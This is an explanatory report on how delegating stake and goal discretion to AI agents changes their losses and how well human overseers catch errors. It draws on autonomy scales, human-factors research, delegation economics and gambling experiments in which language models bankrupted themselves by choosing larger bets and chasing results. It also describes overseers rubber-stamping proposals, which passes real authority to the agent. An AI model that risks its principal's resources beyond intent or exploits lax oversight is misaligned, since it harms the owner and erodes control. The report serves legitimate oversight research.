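# How the degree of delegated discretion changes agent behavior and the effectiveness of oversight

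## What is handed over to an agent, and what its human overseer does

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, such as by editing files, sending messages or buying things. The agent's *discretion* is the set of choices that the person delegating the work lets it make without asking. Usually a person, the *overseer*, also monitors the work and can approve, stop or correct it. The overseer may or may not be the person who delegated the work. In the 1970s, engineers drew up scales for dividing work between people and computers, and researchers have since adapted those scales to language-model agents.

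### Three grants of discretion

An agent might manage a trading account with $10,000 in it. Under the narrowest grant, the owner tells it to buy, say, $500 of a certain share today, and the agent picks only the minute and the type of order. This is *execution discretion*, the freedom to decide how to carry out a given task. If the owner also lets the agent decide how much money goes into each purchase, the agent gains *stake discretion*, the freedom to decide how much to risk on an action. The owner might go further and let the agent decide what profit to aim for and when to quit trading. This is *goal discretion*, the freedom to set or revise what counts as success or when to stop.

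Each grant in the example contains the one before it, but an owner could instead fix every purchase at $500 and let the agent choose its own profit target. The distinction matters because discretion over stakes and discretion over targets can lead to losses in different ways. If a share falls by 20%, a $500 order loses $100. An agent that chooses its own stakes may have put the whole account into that share, and would then lose $2,000. An agent with fixed $500 stakes that decides when to stop would lose only $100 on that fall, but it could raise its target after a win or keep trading to recover a loss, and after twenty such falls it would also have lost $2,000. A cap on order size would prevent the single large loss but not the series of small ones. Betting experiments with language models have tested whether models lose money in these ways when they choose their own stakes and profit targets.

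Giving an agent discretion over its goals also makes its performance harder for the overseer to judge. An owner who asked for a 5% gain can see that a 2% gain fell short. But if the agent set the 5% target itself and later lowered it to 2%, the owner learns very little from a report that the account is "on target".

Researchers on software agents made some of these distinctions long before language models. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) distinguishes closed delegation, where the client specifies the task completely and expects only execution, from open delegation, where the client specifies a result and leaves the plan to the agent. It uses "discretion" much as this report does, to mean that the client has delegated some decision about the task. It also covers commands of the form "if it is the case, do this",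 where the agent must judge whether the condition has been met. An instruction to sell "when the time is right" is such a command, and it delegates part of the stopping decision even though the owner never mentioned goals.

The practical reason they gave for delegating openly is that the client often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full specification would need. The owner of a trading account, for example, is asleep when some of the prices move. The drawback, in their view, is that a more intelligent and autonomous agent is less passively obedient, so its solution is more likely to differ from what the client expected.

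Their paper expressly left out agents with goals of their own, a subject Castelfranchi treated separately. *Guarantees for autonomy in cognitive agent architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) contrasted executive autonomy with motivational autonomy, and *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) listed goal autonomy and discretion as different kinds. Goal discretion falls somewhere between these ideas. A trading agent may have permission to set its own profit target on its owner's behalf, and it can use that permission badly without having any interests of its own. None of these works treats the size of the stake separately.

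### Scales for the human side

Most of the scales that people now apply to AI agents describe how much the human still does. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how operators control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulators. In the condensed form that later authors reproduce, it has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
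2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
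10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger for an overseer than it looks, because it reverses the effect of not responding. If the owner is at lunch when the agent proposes a trade, the trade is blocked at level 5, which requires approval, but goes through at level 6.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) notes that the original table ran to three pages and that its title limited it to decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore meant full autonomy over one step. Later researchers applied the levels to whole activities, and Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken them more seriously than expected. This broader use causes trouble because almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. For example, a trading agent with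 only execution discretion can be at level 10 for "place this order", the same level as an agent with all three kinds of discretion for "look after my savings".

The table also assumes that a person starts the activity. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the human side can request options, and only the computer side can report back. The designer or operator has decided what needs doing before the scale applies, so the scale has no place for a machine that revises the aim. They also doubt that the levels form a true ranking. At level 3 the computer only narrows the options, but if it reduces five thousand shares to three and the owner cannot otherwise see the rest, the computer holds most of the power over the choice. Level 6 implies that the person is watching in time to intervene, yet the table includes no function for stopping the machine.

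Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already answered part of this criticism in 2000, when they proposed that designers can automate four classes of function, or stages, each to its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the action out (recounted in Gawron, 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). The trading agent might collect prices on its own, flag shares that look cheap, and leave both the choice and the order to the owner. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) combines stage and level into a single quantity, the *degree of automation*, which rises when the machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes over a later stage. Its example is an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions, which displays all nearby aircraft at a low degree and, at a high degree, decides to climb and sometimes executes the climb.

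The four stages describe work in finer detail than the ten levels do, and a good deal of the experimental evidence on human monitoring uses them. But they begin with information and end with action, which leaves out the choice of goal. That omission is harmless in a cockpit, where avoiding a collision is a settled goal that nobody would want the automation to reconsider. It makes the stages a poor fit for an agent told to "make the account grow", because that instruction leaves the agent to decide part of the goal.

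Scales written for language-model agents turn to the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and describe five roles:

- The **operator** plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- The **collaborator** shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
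- The **consultant** gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- The **approver** hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs credentials, or wants a sign-off on a consequential action.
- The **observer** can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

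Other researchers have quickly taken up this scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents it alongside scales based on the agent's role or task performance.

The owner's role in the trading account does not determine how much the agent may decide. Suppose the owner is an approver who wants to see every order above some amount. If the amount is $100, the agent has almost no stake discretion; if it is $5,000, the agent can risk half the account on its own. Both arrangements are at the same level. Similarly, the user is an observer both when the agent works through a fixed list of orders with nobody able to intervene and when it invents its own profit target. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five roles with the same user request, for a research report, which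 makes the roles easy to compare but does not show how they differ when the goal comes from elsewhere.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to including it. The framework, written for use inside ExxonMobil, has five levels of allowed autonomy. At the fourth, people set goals, success criteria and guardrails in advance and no longer approve individual steps. At the fifth, people set only policies and operating boundaries, and the agent makes decisions within them. Zheng and colleagues expect the main failures to be unwanted actions at the third level, errors of design or specification at the fourth, and gaps in governance at the fifth. This directly answers whether giving agents more discretion brings different failures or only more of them, but the answer follows from how they define the levels. The one deployed agent they discuss, a data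 engineering tool, illustrates how to assign a level and does not test the prediction.

### Discretion apart from reliability, capability and length of run

Agents with wide discretion also tend to be newer and more capable, and to run for longer with less supervision, so comparing them with older, narrower agents doesn't isolate the effect of discretion. In the trading account, discretion and each of these other factors can be varied separately.

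Reliability is how often the agent does what it should. Two agents can have identical discretion, with permission to place the owner's orders and nothing more, even if one gets an order wrong once in a hundred times and the other once in ten thousand.

Capability is what an agent could do if permitted, and it can change while the permissions stay the same, as when the owner replaces the underlying model with a much stronger one. Zheng and colleagues base their framework on this separation between capability and permission, and compare it to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature. Capability limits the autonomy an organisation may allow, and risk determines how far below that limit the agent should stay. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, but the test they propose partly conflicts with this. It assigns the highest autonomy level to an agent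 that passes a benchmark without help, and lower levels to agents that need more help. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, but an owner may insist on approving everything even when the agent needs none.

Run length needs the most care because it is easily mistaken for broad discretion. An agent that buys $50 of the same fund every Monday has no more discretion after ten years than after a month, but it has had many more chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent and occur in 1% of orders, the chance of at least one is about 4% over the four orders in a month and above 99% over the 520 in ten years. An experiment that gave goal discretion to a long-running agent and withheld it from a short-running one could therefore find more failures in the first even if goal discretion had no effect.

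The owner changes only the agent's discretion by adding one permission, such as the right to choose the size of each order, and keeping the model, account, month and supervision the same.

Two other properties are often grouped under autonomy. One is reach, the tools and systems an agent can access, which some authors call agency. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day, which has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The other property is reversibility. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and the tools, not on who authorised it, so a bad trade is no easier to reverse if the owner approved it.

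### What happens to the person watching

How closely to monitor the agent is also a separate choice. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options for checking the result of a delegated task: the client can do it, delegate it to the agent doing the work, delegate it to a third party, or give it up. An owner can combine any of these with any degree of discretion, and might, for example, have a person review every trade made by an agent that sets its own targets but leave one that only executes orders unchecked for a year.

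A human overseer who keeps the job of checking may still do it badly. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have named several ways this happens.

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, so that failures slip past. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), it occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Many laboratory experiments on monitoring have measured it. An owner who samples one trade in fifty from a nearly faultless agent will miss an occasional error but isn't necessarily complacent, because so few failures may not warrant more checking.

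*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, the owner buys because the agent recommended buying, or assumes that all is well because no alert has appeared. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, classify both problems as "misuse", meaning too much reliance on automation, which results in monitoring failures and biased decisions.

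The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency of people to miss more rare events the longer they keep watch. Its cause is different from that of complacency, since an overseer who has no trust in the agent and nothing else to do can still catch fewer bad trades in the second hour than in the first.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what comes next. For the trading account, this would be knowing which shares the agent holds, that most of them are in one industry, and that bad news for that industry would lower their prices together. An owner may know which shares the agent holds but not know the other two things.

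The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the difficulty of taking over from automation after only watching it. SA Technologies, in training slides on situation awareness, describes it as trouble keeping track of the state of both the automation and the system it controls. Wickens traces it to several breakdowns. People look less at a process when a reliable machine is handling it, so they are slow to notice a fault. They also understand its state less well, partly because people remember what they have done better than what they have watched, and partly because many machines display little of what they are doing and why. Their manual skill also decays over time. Better alerts would help people notice a fault, but an owner who has not placed a trade in two years may still not know how to close the positions.

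Approval systems also create a risk of *approval fatigue*, in which a person pays less and less attention to the requests they approve because there are so many. Feng and colleagues raise this as an open question for the approver role and worry about "meaningless rubber stamping".

### Scoring an overseer

To show that people oversee an agent less well, we need to measure how many good actions they block as well as the share of bad actions they catch. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 trades, of which 20 are bad. An overseer who rejects every proposal catches all 20 but also blocks the 980 good trades, which makes the agent useless to the account's owner.

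A fair score therefore needs two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of bad actions that the overseer stops, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of good actions that the overseer wrongly stops. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines them into a measure of sensitivity called d' ("d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula assumes that every action gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is, and that the overseer stops any action that seems more suspicious than a personal threshold. The impressions from good and bad actions form two overlapping bell curves, which the theory assumes are equally wide. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d', which measures how well the overseer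 tells bad actions from good ones, whatever the threshold.

For example, an overseer who stops 80% of the bad trades and 10% of the good ones would have a d' of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. This overseer would catch 16 of the 20 bad trades and block 98 good ones. A more lenient overseer who stops 50% of the bad trades and 1.7% of the good ones would catch 10 bad trades and block about 17 good ones, also with a d' of about 2.1. The two distinguish bad trades from good ones equally well but use different thresholds. Which overseer the owner should prefer depends on what a bad trade costs compared with a blocked good one.

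An overseer who rejects 99% of all work regardless of quality has the same z for good and bad work, and so a d' of zero. The same is true of one who approves 99%. Rejecting or approving nearly everything only requires an extreme threshold and involves no skill at telling good work from bad. At exactly 100%, both z values are infinite and d' is undefined, so analysts adjust such rates slightly before calculating d'.

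Inattention lowers d'. If the overseer with the 80% hit rate reads only 40% of the proposals, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread, the hit rate drops to 32%, the false alarm rate drops to 4%, and d' falls from 2.1 to about 1.3, even though the overseer judges the trades they read as well as before. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a low d' alone whether an overseer looked and failed to see the problem or never looked, and has to record what the overseer opened to find out.

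## Economic and decision theory on discretion and checking

An overseer who reads only 40% of an agent's proposals may be inattentive, or may have correctly judged that the rest are not worth the time. To tell which, we need to know how much checking the agent warrants, which depends partly on how much it is allowed to decide. For decades, economists have studied how much to delegate and how much to check, mostly in the case of managers and their subordinates. They call the person who delegates a decision the *principal* and whoever makes it the *agent*, which may be a person or a machine.

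### The best limit on a biased agent

In 1984 the economist Bengt Holmström published a model of delegation that much later work builds on. In the model, a principal relies on an agent who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well and can only fix in advance which actions to allow. Allowing more actions lets the agent make more use of what it knows, but also lets it follow its own preference. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best set of permitted actions under more general conditions and showed that a single unbroken range of actions is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

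*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates Holmström's standard case, which also fits the trading account. Suppose the agent decides what share of the $10,000 to invest in a trade. The right share, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent can see it. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen share and x, so large errors count for much more than small ones. The agent wants to invest x + b, where b is its bias. If b = 0.2, it always wants to invest $2,000 too much.

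If the owner lets the agent choose any stake, the gap is always b and the loss is b², or 0.040. If the owner fixes the stake instead, the best one is half the account, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the owner sets a cap, k. When x is below k − b, the agent stakes what it wants and the loss is b². When x is higher, the agent stakes k and the loss is (k − x)². Averaging over all values of x gives:

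expected loss = b²(k − b) + [b³ + (1 − k)³] / 3

As k rises, the expected loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − k)², which is zero when k = 1 − b. For b = 0.2, the best cap is therefore 0.8, or $8,000, and the expected loss falls to about 0.029. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the intuition that the best cap is the action the principal would choose knowing only that the agent has hit the cap. Here the agent hits it whenever x is above 0.6, so the principal would choose the average of the values from 0.6 to 1, which is 0.8.

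| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The best cap tightens as the agent's bias b grows, and at b = 0.5 it leaves the agent no useful choice. At b = 0.3, full discretion is already worse than none, but capped discretion is better than both. Bad results from an unrestricted agent therefore don't show that the owner should remove all its discretion.

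A cap also leaves most of the loss in place. Of the 0.029 that remains at b = 0.2, 0.024 comes from trades below the cap, where the agent still stakes $2,000 too much. This is one reason to expect caps to help only partly. In betting experiments with language models, caps did not remove the harm from letting the models choose their bets.

The calculation assumes that the owner knows b and that b stays the same. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* drops the first assumption. In its model, a single cap for all agents is still best if the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors hurt the principal disproportionately.

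A bias that changes after the owner has set the cap is harder to handle, and goal discretion makes such a change more likely. For example, a trading agent that raises its profit target after a loss may then want larger stakes. If b rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the cap stays at 0.8, the expected loss triples to 0.088, slightly more than if the agent had no choice.

The owner must also stick to the cap. Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational delegation* (2007) studied principals who can only partly commit to a rule and found that a cap is still best when the agent's bias is small.

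The best rule can also change when the agent has to make an effort to learn x, which it knows without effort in Holmström's model. Ball and Gao show that the best rule may then forbid the moderate choice the agent would make without that information. For example, an owner might ban medium-sized stakes so that the agent has to research a trade before it can place a sensible one. They also find that, under some conditions, a slightly biased agent serves the principal better than an unbiased one, because banning its favourite uninformed choice harms the principal less.

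Anesi and Seidmann find gaps for a different reason, when only a few situations are possible. In their example, a jury would like to compromise on a lesser charge when the evidence for murder is unclear, but the judge tells the jurors to convict on that charge only if they agree that the defendant committed the lesser offence. As the number of possible situations grows, the best rule approaches Holmström's simple cap.

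### Formal and real authority

In Holmström's model the agent makes no mistakes and nobody checks its work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lets both the principal and the agent put effort into learning which project is best. The paper distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A principal who learns which project is best picks her own favourite. One who doesn't will approve whatever the agent recommends, because she expects to gain something from it and might choose something much worse by herself. The agent then has real authority, even though she could still overrule it.

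In their model, being informed is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal, where B is the profit from her best project, e is the chance that the agent has found a project to recommend, and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite. If B is $1,000 and both e and α are 0.9, being informed is worth $190. If the agent becomes more trustworthy and α rises to 0.99, the value drops to $109. If B then rises to $10,000, the value rises to $1,090. The principal should therefore investigate less as the agent becomes more trustworthy, and more as the stakes grow.

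A principal who is too busy to check an agent's proposals has in effect given the agent authority. An owner who must approve 200 orders before the market opens has formal authority over all of them, but real authority only over the few she has time to understand. Aghion and Tirole show that urgency also shifts real authority to the agent, and that a principal who trusts the agent enough will approve an urgent proposal without looking at it. So even an overseer without approval fatigue would rubber-stamp proposals if investigating each one took too much effort.

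They argue that this loss of control also has a benefit, because subordinates try harder to find good projects when they expect their boss to overrule them less often. In their model, a firm therefore always profits from overloading its managers somewhat. An AI agent probably wouldn't look harder for good trades just because its owner had stopped reading its proposals. If it doesn't, the owner loses control without getting better trades in return.

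They also describe an arrangement close to the observer role with an off-switch. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop the project later, at a cost. She intervenes only if the harm exceeds that cost, so she leaves smaller mistakes uncorrected even when she notices them.

### How a better AI can reduce human effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a human working alongside an AI system. The AI finds the principal's best option with probability q, and otherwise finds nothing. The human can also search, but searching takes effort. If the AI has the final say, the human's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing. As q rises, this happens less often, so the human puts in less effort. Effort also falls when the human has the final say, because the human can fall back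 on the AI's suggestion, but it falls by less.

Their simplest example shows how this can hurt the principal. The human's effort, measured as the chance of finding a project, is 1 − q. Suppose the best option is worth $1,000 and the human's favourite is worth $900 to the principal. With no AI, the human always finds a project, and the principal gets $900. With an AI that succeeds half the time and has the final say:

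- The AI finds the best option in half of the cases, which contributes $500 on average.
- In the other half, the human finds a project only half the time, which contributes another $225.

The total is $725, so the principal was better off without the AI. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time for the principal to break even.

This result depends on how strongly people respond to the incentive. Athey and colleagues show that a better AI always benefits the principal if human effort falls slowly enough in response, or if the human's aims are far enough from the principal's. They conclude that where effort falls quickly, an organisation may do best with an AI that is less reliable than it could be. It may even gain from a biased AI, because the human dislikes the AI's choices enough to keep working.

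The human in this model searches for good options and doesn't inspect the AI's work for bad ones. The same incentive could still affect an overseer, because they would rarely find errors in the work of a nearly faultless agent.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple expected-cost calculation covers an overseer who inspects individual actions. Let p be the chance that an action is bad, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that a check catches it, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the overseer pays c and still loses p(1 − d)L on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

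p × d × L > c

Suppose a check catches 80% of bad trades and costs $2 of the owner's time.

| Chance of a bad trade | Loss from a bad trade | Expected saving from a check | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1,000 | $8.00 | Yes |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $0.80 | No |
| 0.001 | $10,000 | $8.00 | Yes |

When the agent becomes ten times more reliable, the owner should stop checking $1,000 trades. If the agent then starts making trades that could lose $10,000, the owner should start checking again, because the added discretion over stakes raises the benefit of checking by exactly as much as the added reliability lowered it.

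After months of trades without an error, the owner may notice only that the agent has become more reliable. But an agent with stake discretion can raise the possible loss, L, from one trade to the next without any change in its instructions, and a large order may look like any other in a list of approvals. The owner could set a threshold and check any trade that could lose more than that amount. At p = 0.001, checking is worthwhile above $2,500. The threshold should apply to the total at risk, because ten $1,000 orders for the same share expose the account as much as one $10,000 order.

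The owner also has to estimate p from the agent's record. For a possible loss of $1,000, checking stops being worthwhile once p is below 0.0025. If failures are independent and the owner would have noticed each one, the owner needs about 1,200 trades without a failure to be 95% confident that p is that low. For a possible loss of $10,000, the owner needs about 12,000. Even then, the owner can't infer much about large trades from a record of small ones if the agent chooses its stakes badly.

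The rule leaves out the cost of false alarms. If the overseer wrongly blocks 10% of good trades and each blocked trade loses $5 in profit, the total cost of a check is about $2.50. The rule also treats d as fixed, although tired or unpractised overseers catch less. If d fell to 0.15, even the $10,000 trade would no longer be worth checking at p = 0.001. The owner would then do better to improve the checks than to give them up.

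Models of checking disagree about how reliability should affect how often people check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while they do others, and finds that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Whether people are rational to look less at reliable machines therefore depends partly on what they lose in the task by looking or not looking. Laboratory experiments on monitoring have examined this question.

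### Bainbridge's ironies

The economic models assume that an overseer who decides to check can do it competently. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge disputed this for industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automation can make the human part of the work harder, in these steps:

1. **Designers automate what they can.** They see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support, and the designers' own errors become a source of trouble.
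2. **The remaining job is to monitor the system and take over when it fails.** Taking over requires both manual skill and an understanding of the process.
3. **Skills fade without use.** An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After long enough spent only watching, the expert may perform like the beginner. But a takeover usually happens when something has gone wrong, and calls for more skill than usual.
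4. **Understanding takes practice and time.** People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need to know its current state, and some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time for this.
5. **People cannot watch for rare events for long.** Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge puts the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. Alarms can do the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
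6. **The operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions.** If the owners installed a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot check in real time that each decision is right. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task".

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

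The sixth step is the weakest when applied to AI agents, because checking a decision can be easier than making it. An owner who is worse than the agent at picking shares can still see that an order is ten times the usual size. The argument is stronger when the owner has to judge whether the trade was a good idea.

Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. The system should shut down automatically when it fails, if shutting down is cheap and simple. Machines should also fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators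 alert, because they would stop trusting it. This warning is a practical objection to the deliberately unreliable AI that Athey and colleagues consider.

Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, judged that designers had still not solved these problems, citing later research and accident investigations. Accident investigations can show that the problems occur, but not how often operators take over successfully.

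### Predictions for experiments

These theories lead to predictions that experiments can test:

- **Stakes:** If an agent is biased towards large stakes, letting it choose them will increase its losses even when the model, task and supervision stay the same. A cap will remove only part of the increase.
- **Goals:** If setting its own targets makes an agent want more risk as it goes along, goal discretion will increase losses under an unchanged cap.
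- **Reliability:** People will check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. This may be sensible, so experimenters also need to raise the stakes at constant reliability and see whether checking increases.
- **Teamwork:** A person working with a moderately good machine can do worse than the person alone.
- **Workload:** Overseers with more to approve, or less time, will approve more without looking. Bainbridge quotes an observation that points the other way, in which operators overrode the computer more often when they were busy.
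- **Takeover:** People who have only watched will take over more slowly and less well than people who have been doing the work.
- **Incentives:** If overseers miss failures because checking doesn't pay, higher rewards for catching them should restore detection. If Bainbridge is right about vigilance and lost skill, rewards will help much less.

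## Experiments that let language models choose their bets and profit targets

Betting games are a good way to test the predictions about stakes and goals, because the experimenter knows the odds of every bet and can change one permission at a time. The most detailed experiments of this kind are in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). Six language models gambled with simulated money. In some games the models chose their own bets, and in some they set their own profit targets. "Addiction" in the title means a pattern of betting that fits clinical criteria for problem gambling, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that a model feels craving.

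### The slot machine

The model started each game with $100 and could bet on a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. In each round it could bet or stop, and the game ended when it stopped or ran out of money. The machine returned an average of $9 for every $10 bet, so a player who knew the odds would do best to stop before the first bet.

In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet any whole number of dollars from $5 to $100 that its balance covered. Lee and colleagues combined these two rules with 32 versions of the prompt, made by including or omitting each of five passages: an instruction to the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games in each of the 64 conditions.

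| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average rounds with $10 bets | Average rounds with free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

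Every model went bankrupt more often and lost more money when it chose its own bets. The average loss per game rose from about $10 to $60 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and from $1.60 to $7.41 for GPT-4.1-mini.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Part of this gap follows from the rules of the game. A player with $100 who bets $10 a round can go bankrupt within ten rounds only by losing all ten bets, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. A player who bets the whole $100 at once has a 70% chance of going bankrupt after one round. In 320 of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies with freely chosen bets, a single large first bet ended the game.

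Small bets only delay bankruptcy for a player who never stops. Each $10 bet loses $1 on average, so the money lasts an average of 100 rounds. The table gives the chance of bankruptcy for a player who makes the same bet every round and doesn't stop voluntarily.

| Bet each round | Within 3 rounds | Within 10 rounds | Within 15 rounds | Within 28 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 3% | 7% | 28% |
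| $20 | 0% | 29% | 45% | 62% |
| A third of the starting $100 | 34% | 58% | 69% | 79% |

A model can therefore go bankrupt by betting more or by playing longer. With free bets, Claude 3.5 Haiku played about 28 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 20.5% of games, a lower rate than for a player making constant $10 bets for 28 rounds. LLaMA's free bets averaged $20 over a similar number of rounds, and its bankruptcy rate of 72% is not far above the 62% in the table. These comparisons are rough because they use averages, and games differ in length, but they show that a model that plays this long can go bankrupt without betting wildly.

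### Measuring loss chasing

Lee and colleagues also measured how the models bet from round to round. Their three indicators use the ratio r(t), which is the bet in round t divided by the balance before it:

- **Betting aggression** is the average of min(r(t), 1) over all betting rounds. The cap at 1 covers rare replies that named a bet larger than the balance.
- **Loss chasing** is the average of max(0, [r(t+1) − r(t)] / r(t)) over the losing rounds that another bet followed. It measures how much the ratio rises after a loss, and counts any fall as zero.
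- **Extreme betting** is the share of betting rounds in which r(t) is at least 0.5.

Suppose a model bets $20 of its $100 and loses, then bets $40 of the remaining $80, loses again and stops. The ratios of bet to balance are 0.2 and 0.5, so aggression is 0.35, loss chasing is 1.5 (a rise of 150%) and extreme betting is 0.5.

The loss-chasing indicator is based on the ratio of a model's bet to its remaining money, which rises after a loss even if the bet stays the same, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A model that bets $10 of $100, loses, and bets $10 of the remaining $90 scores a rise of 11%. In the games with fixed $10 bets, the ratio rose by 10% after a single loss. With free bets it rose by 58%, so the models did risk more of their money after losing. But it also rose by 28% after a single win. The models were therefore responding to recent results in general, and some of them escalated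 mainly after wins.

Evidence of loss chasing from other experiments is mixed. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, gave several models short scenarios about earlier gains and losses and collected more than 53,000 usable bets. People tend to bet more after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in a share they hold, and less once the loss is settled. The models bet more after large open losses but less after small ones, and unlike people, they also bet more after settled losses. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models became less averse to risk when their wealth was negative, which would encourage chasing. However, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120B was no more likely to continue a failing project because of money already spent, whereas the same information shifts people's choices by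 about 35 percentage points. Unlike the basic slot-machine prompt, its scenarios stated explicitly that continuing had poor prospects.

### Equal limits, and one freedom at a time

With free bets, the model chooses the amount and can also risk up to ten times as much as with $10 bets. To separate the effects of these two differences, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every round, and the other could bet any amount up to it. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played 50 games under each rule at each maximum, with all five extra passages in the prompt. The table shows the average across the three models.

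| Maximum bet | Bankrupt when the model must bet the maximum | Bankrupt when it can bet less | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% | 7.3 |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% | 37.3 |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% | 22.0 |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% | 45.3 |

Models allowed to bet less did so, but still went bankrupt more often. With a $70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini's chosen bets averaged about $21. Bankruptcy with chosen bets was five times as common with a $70 maximum as with a $10 maximum. A lower cap reduced the harm without removing it, as delegation theory predicts for a biased agent.

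Lee and colleagues then tried to identify which part of the freedom causes the damage. They had LLaMA-3.1-8B play under four rules, each adding one freedom to the previous rule. It played 200 games under the rule that let it choose once and 100 under each of the others.

| Who sets the bet | Bankrupt | Games with any bet | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
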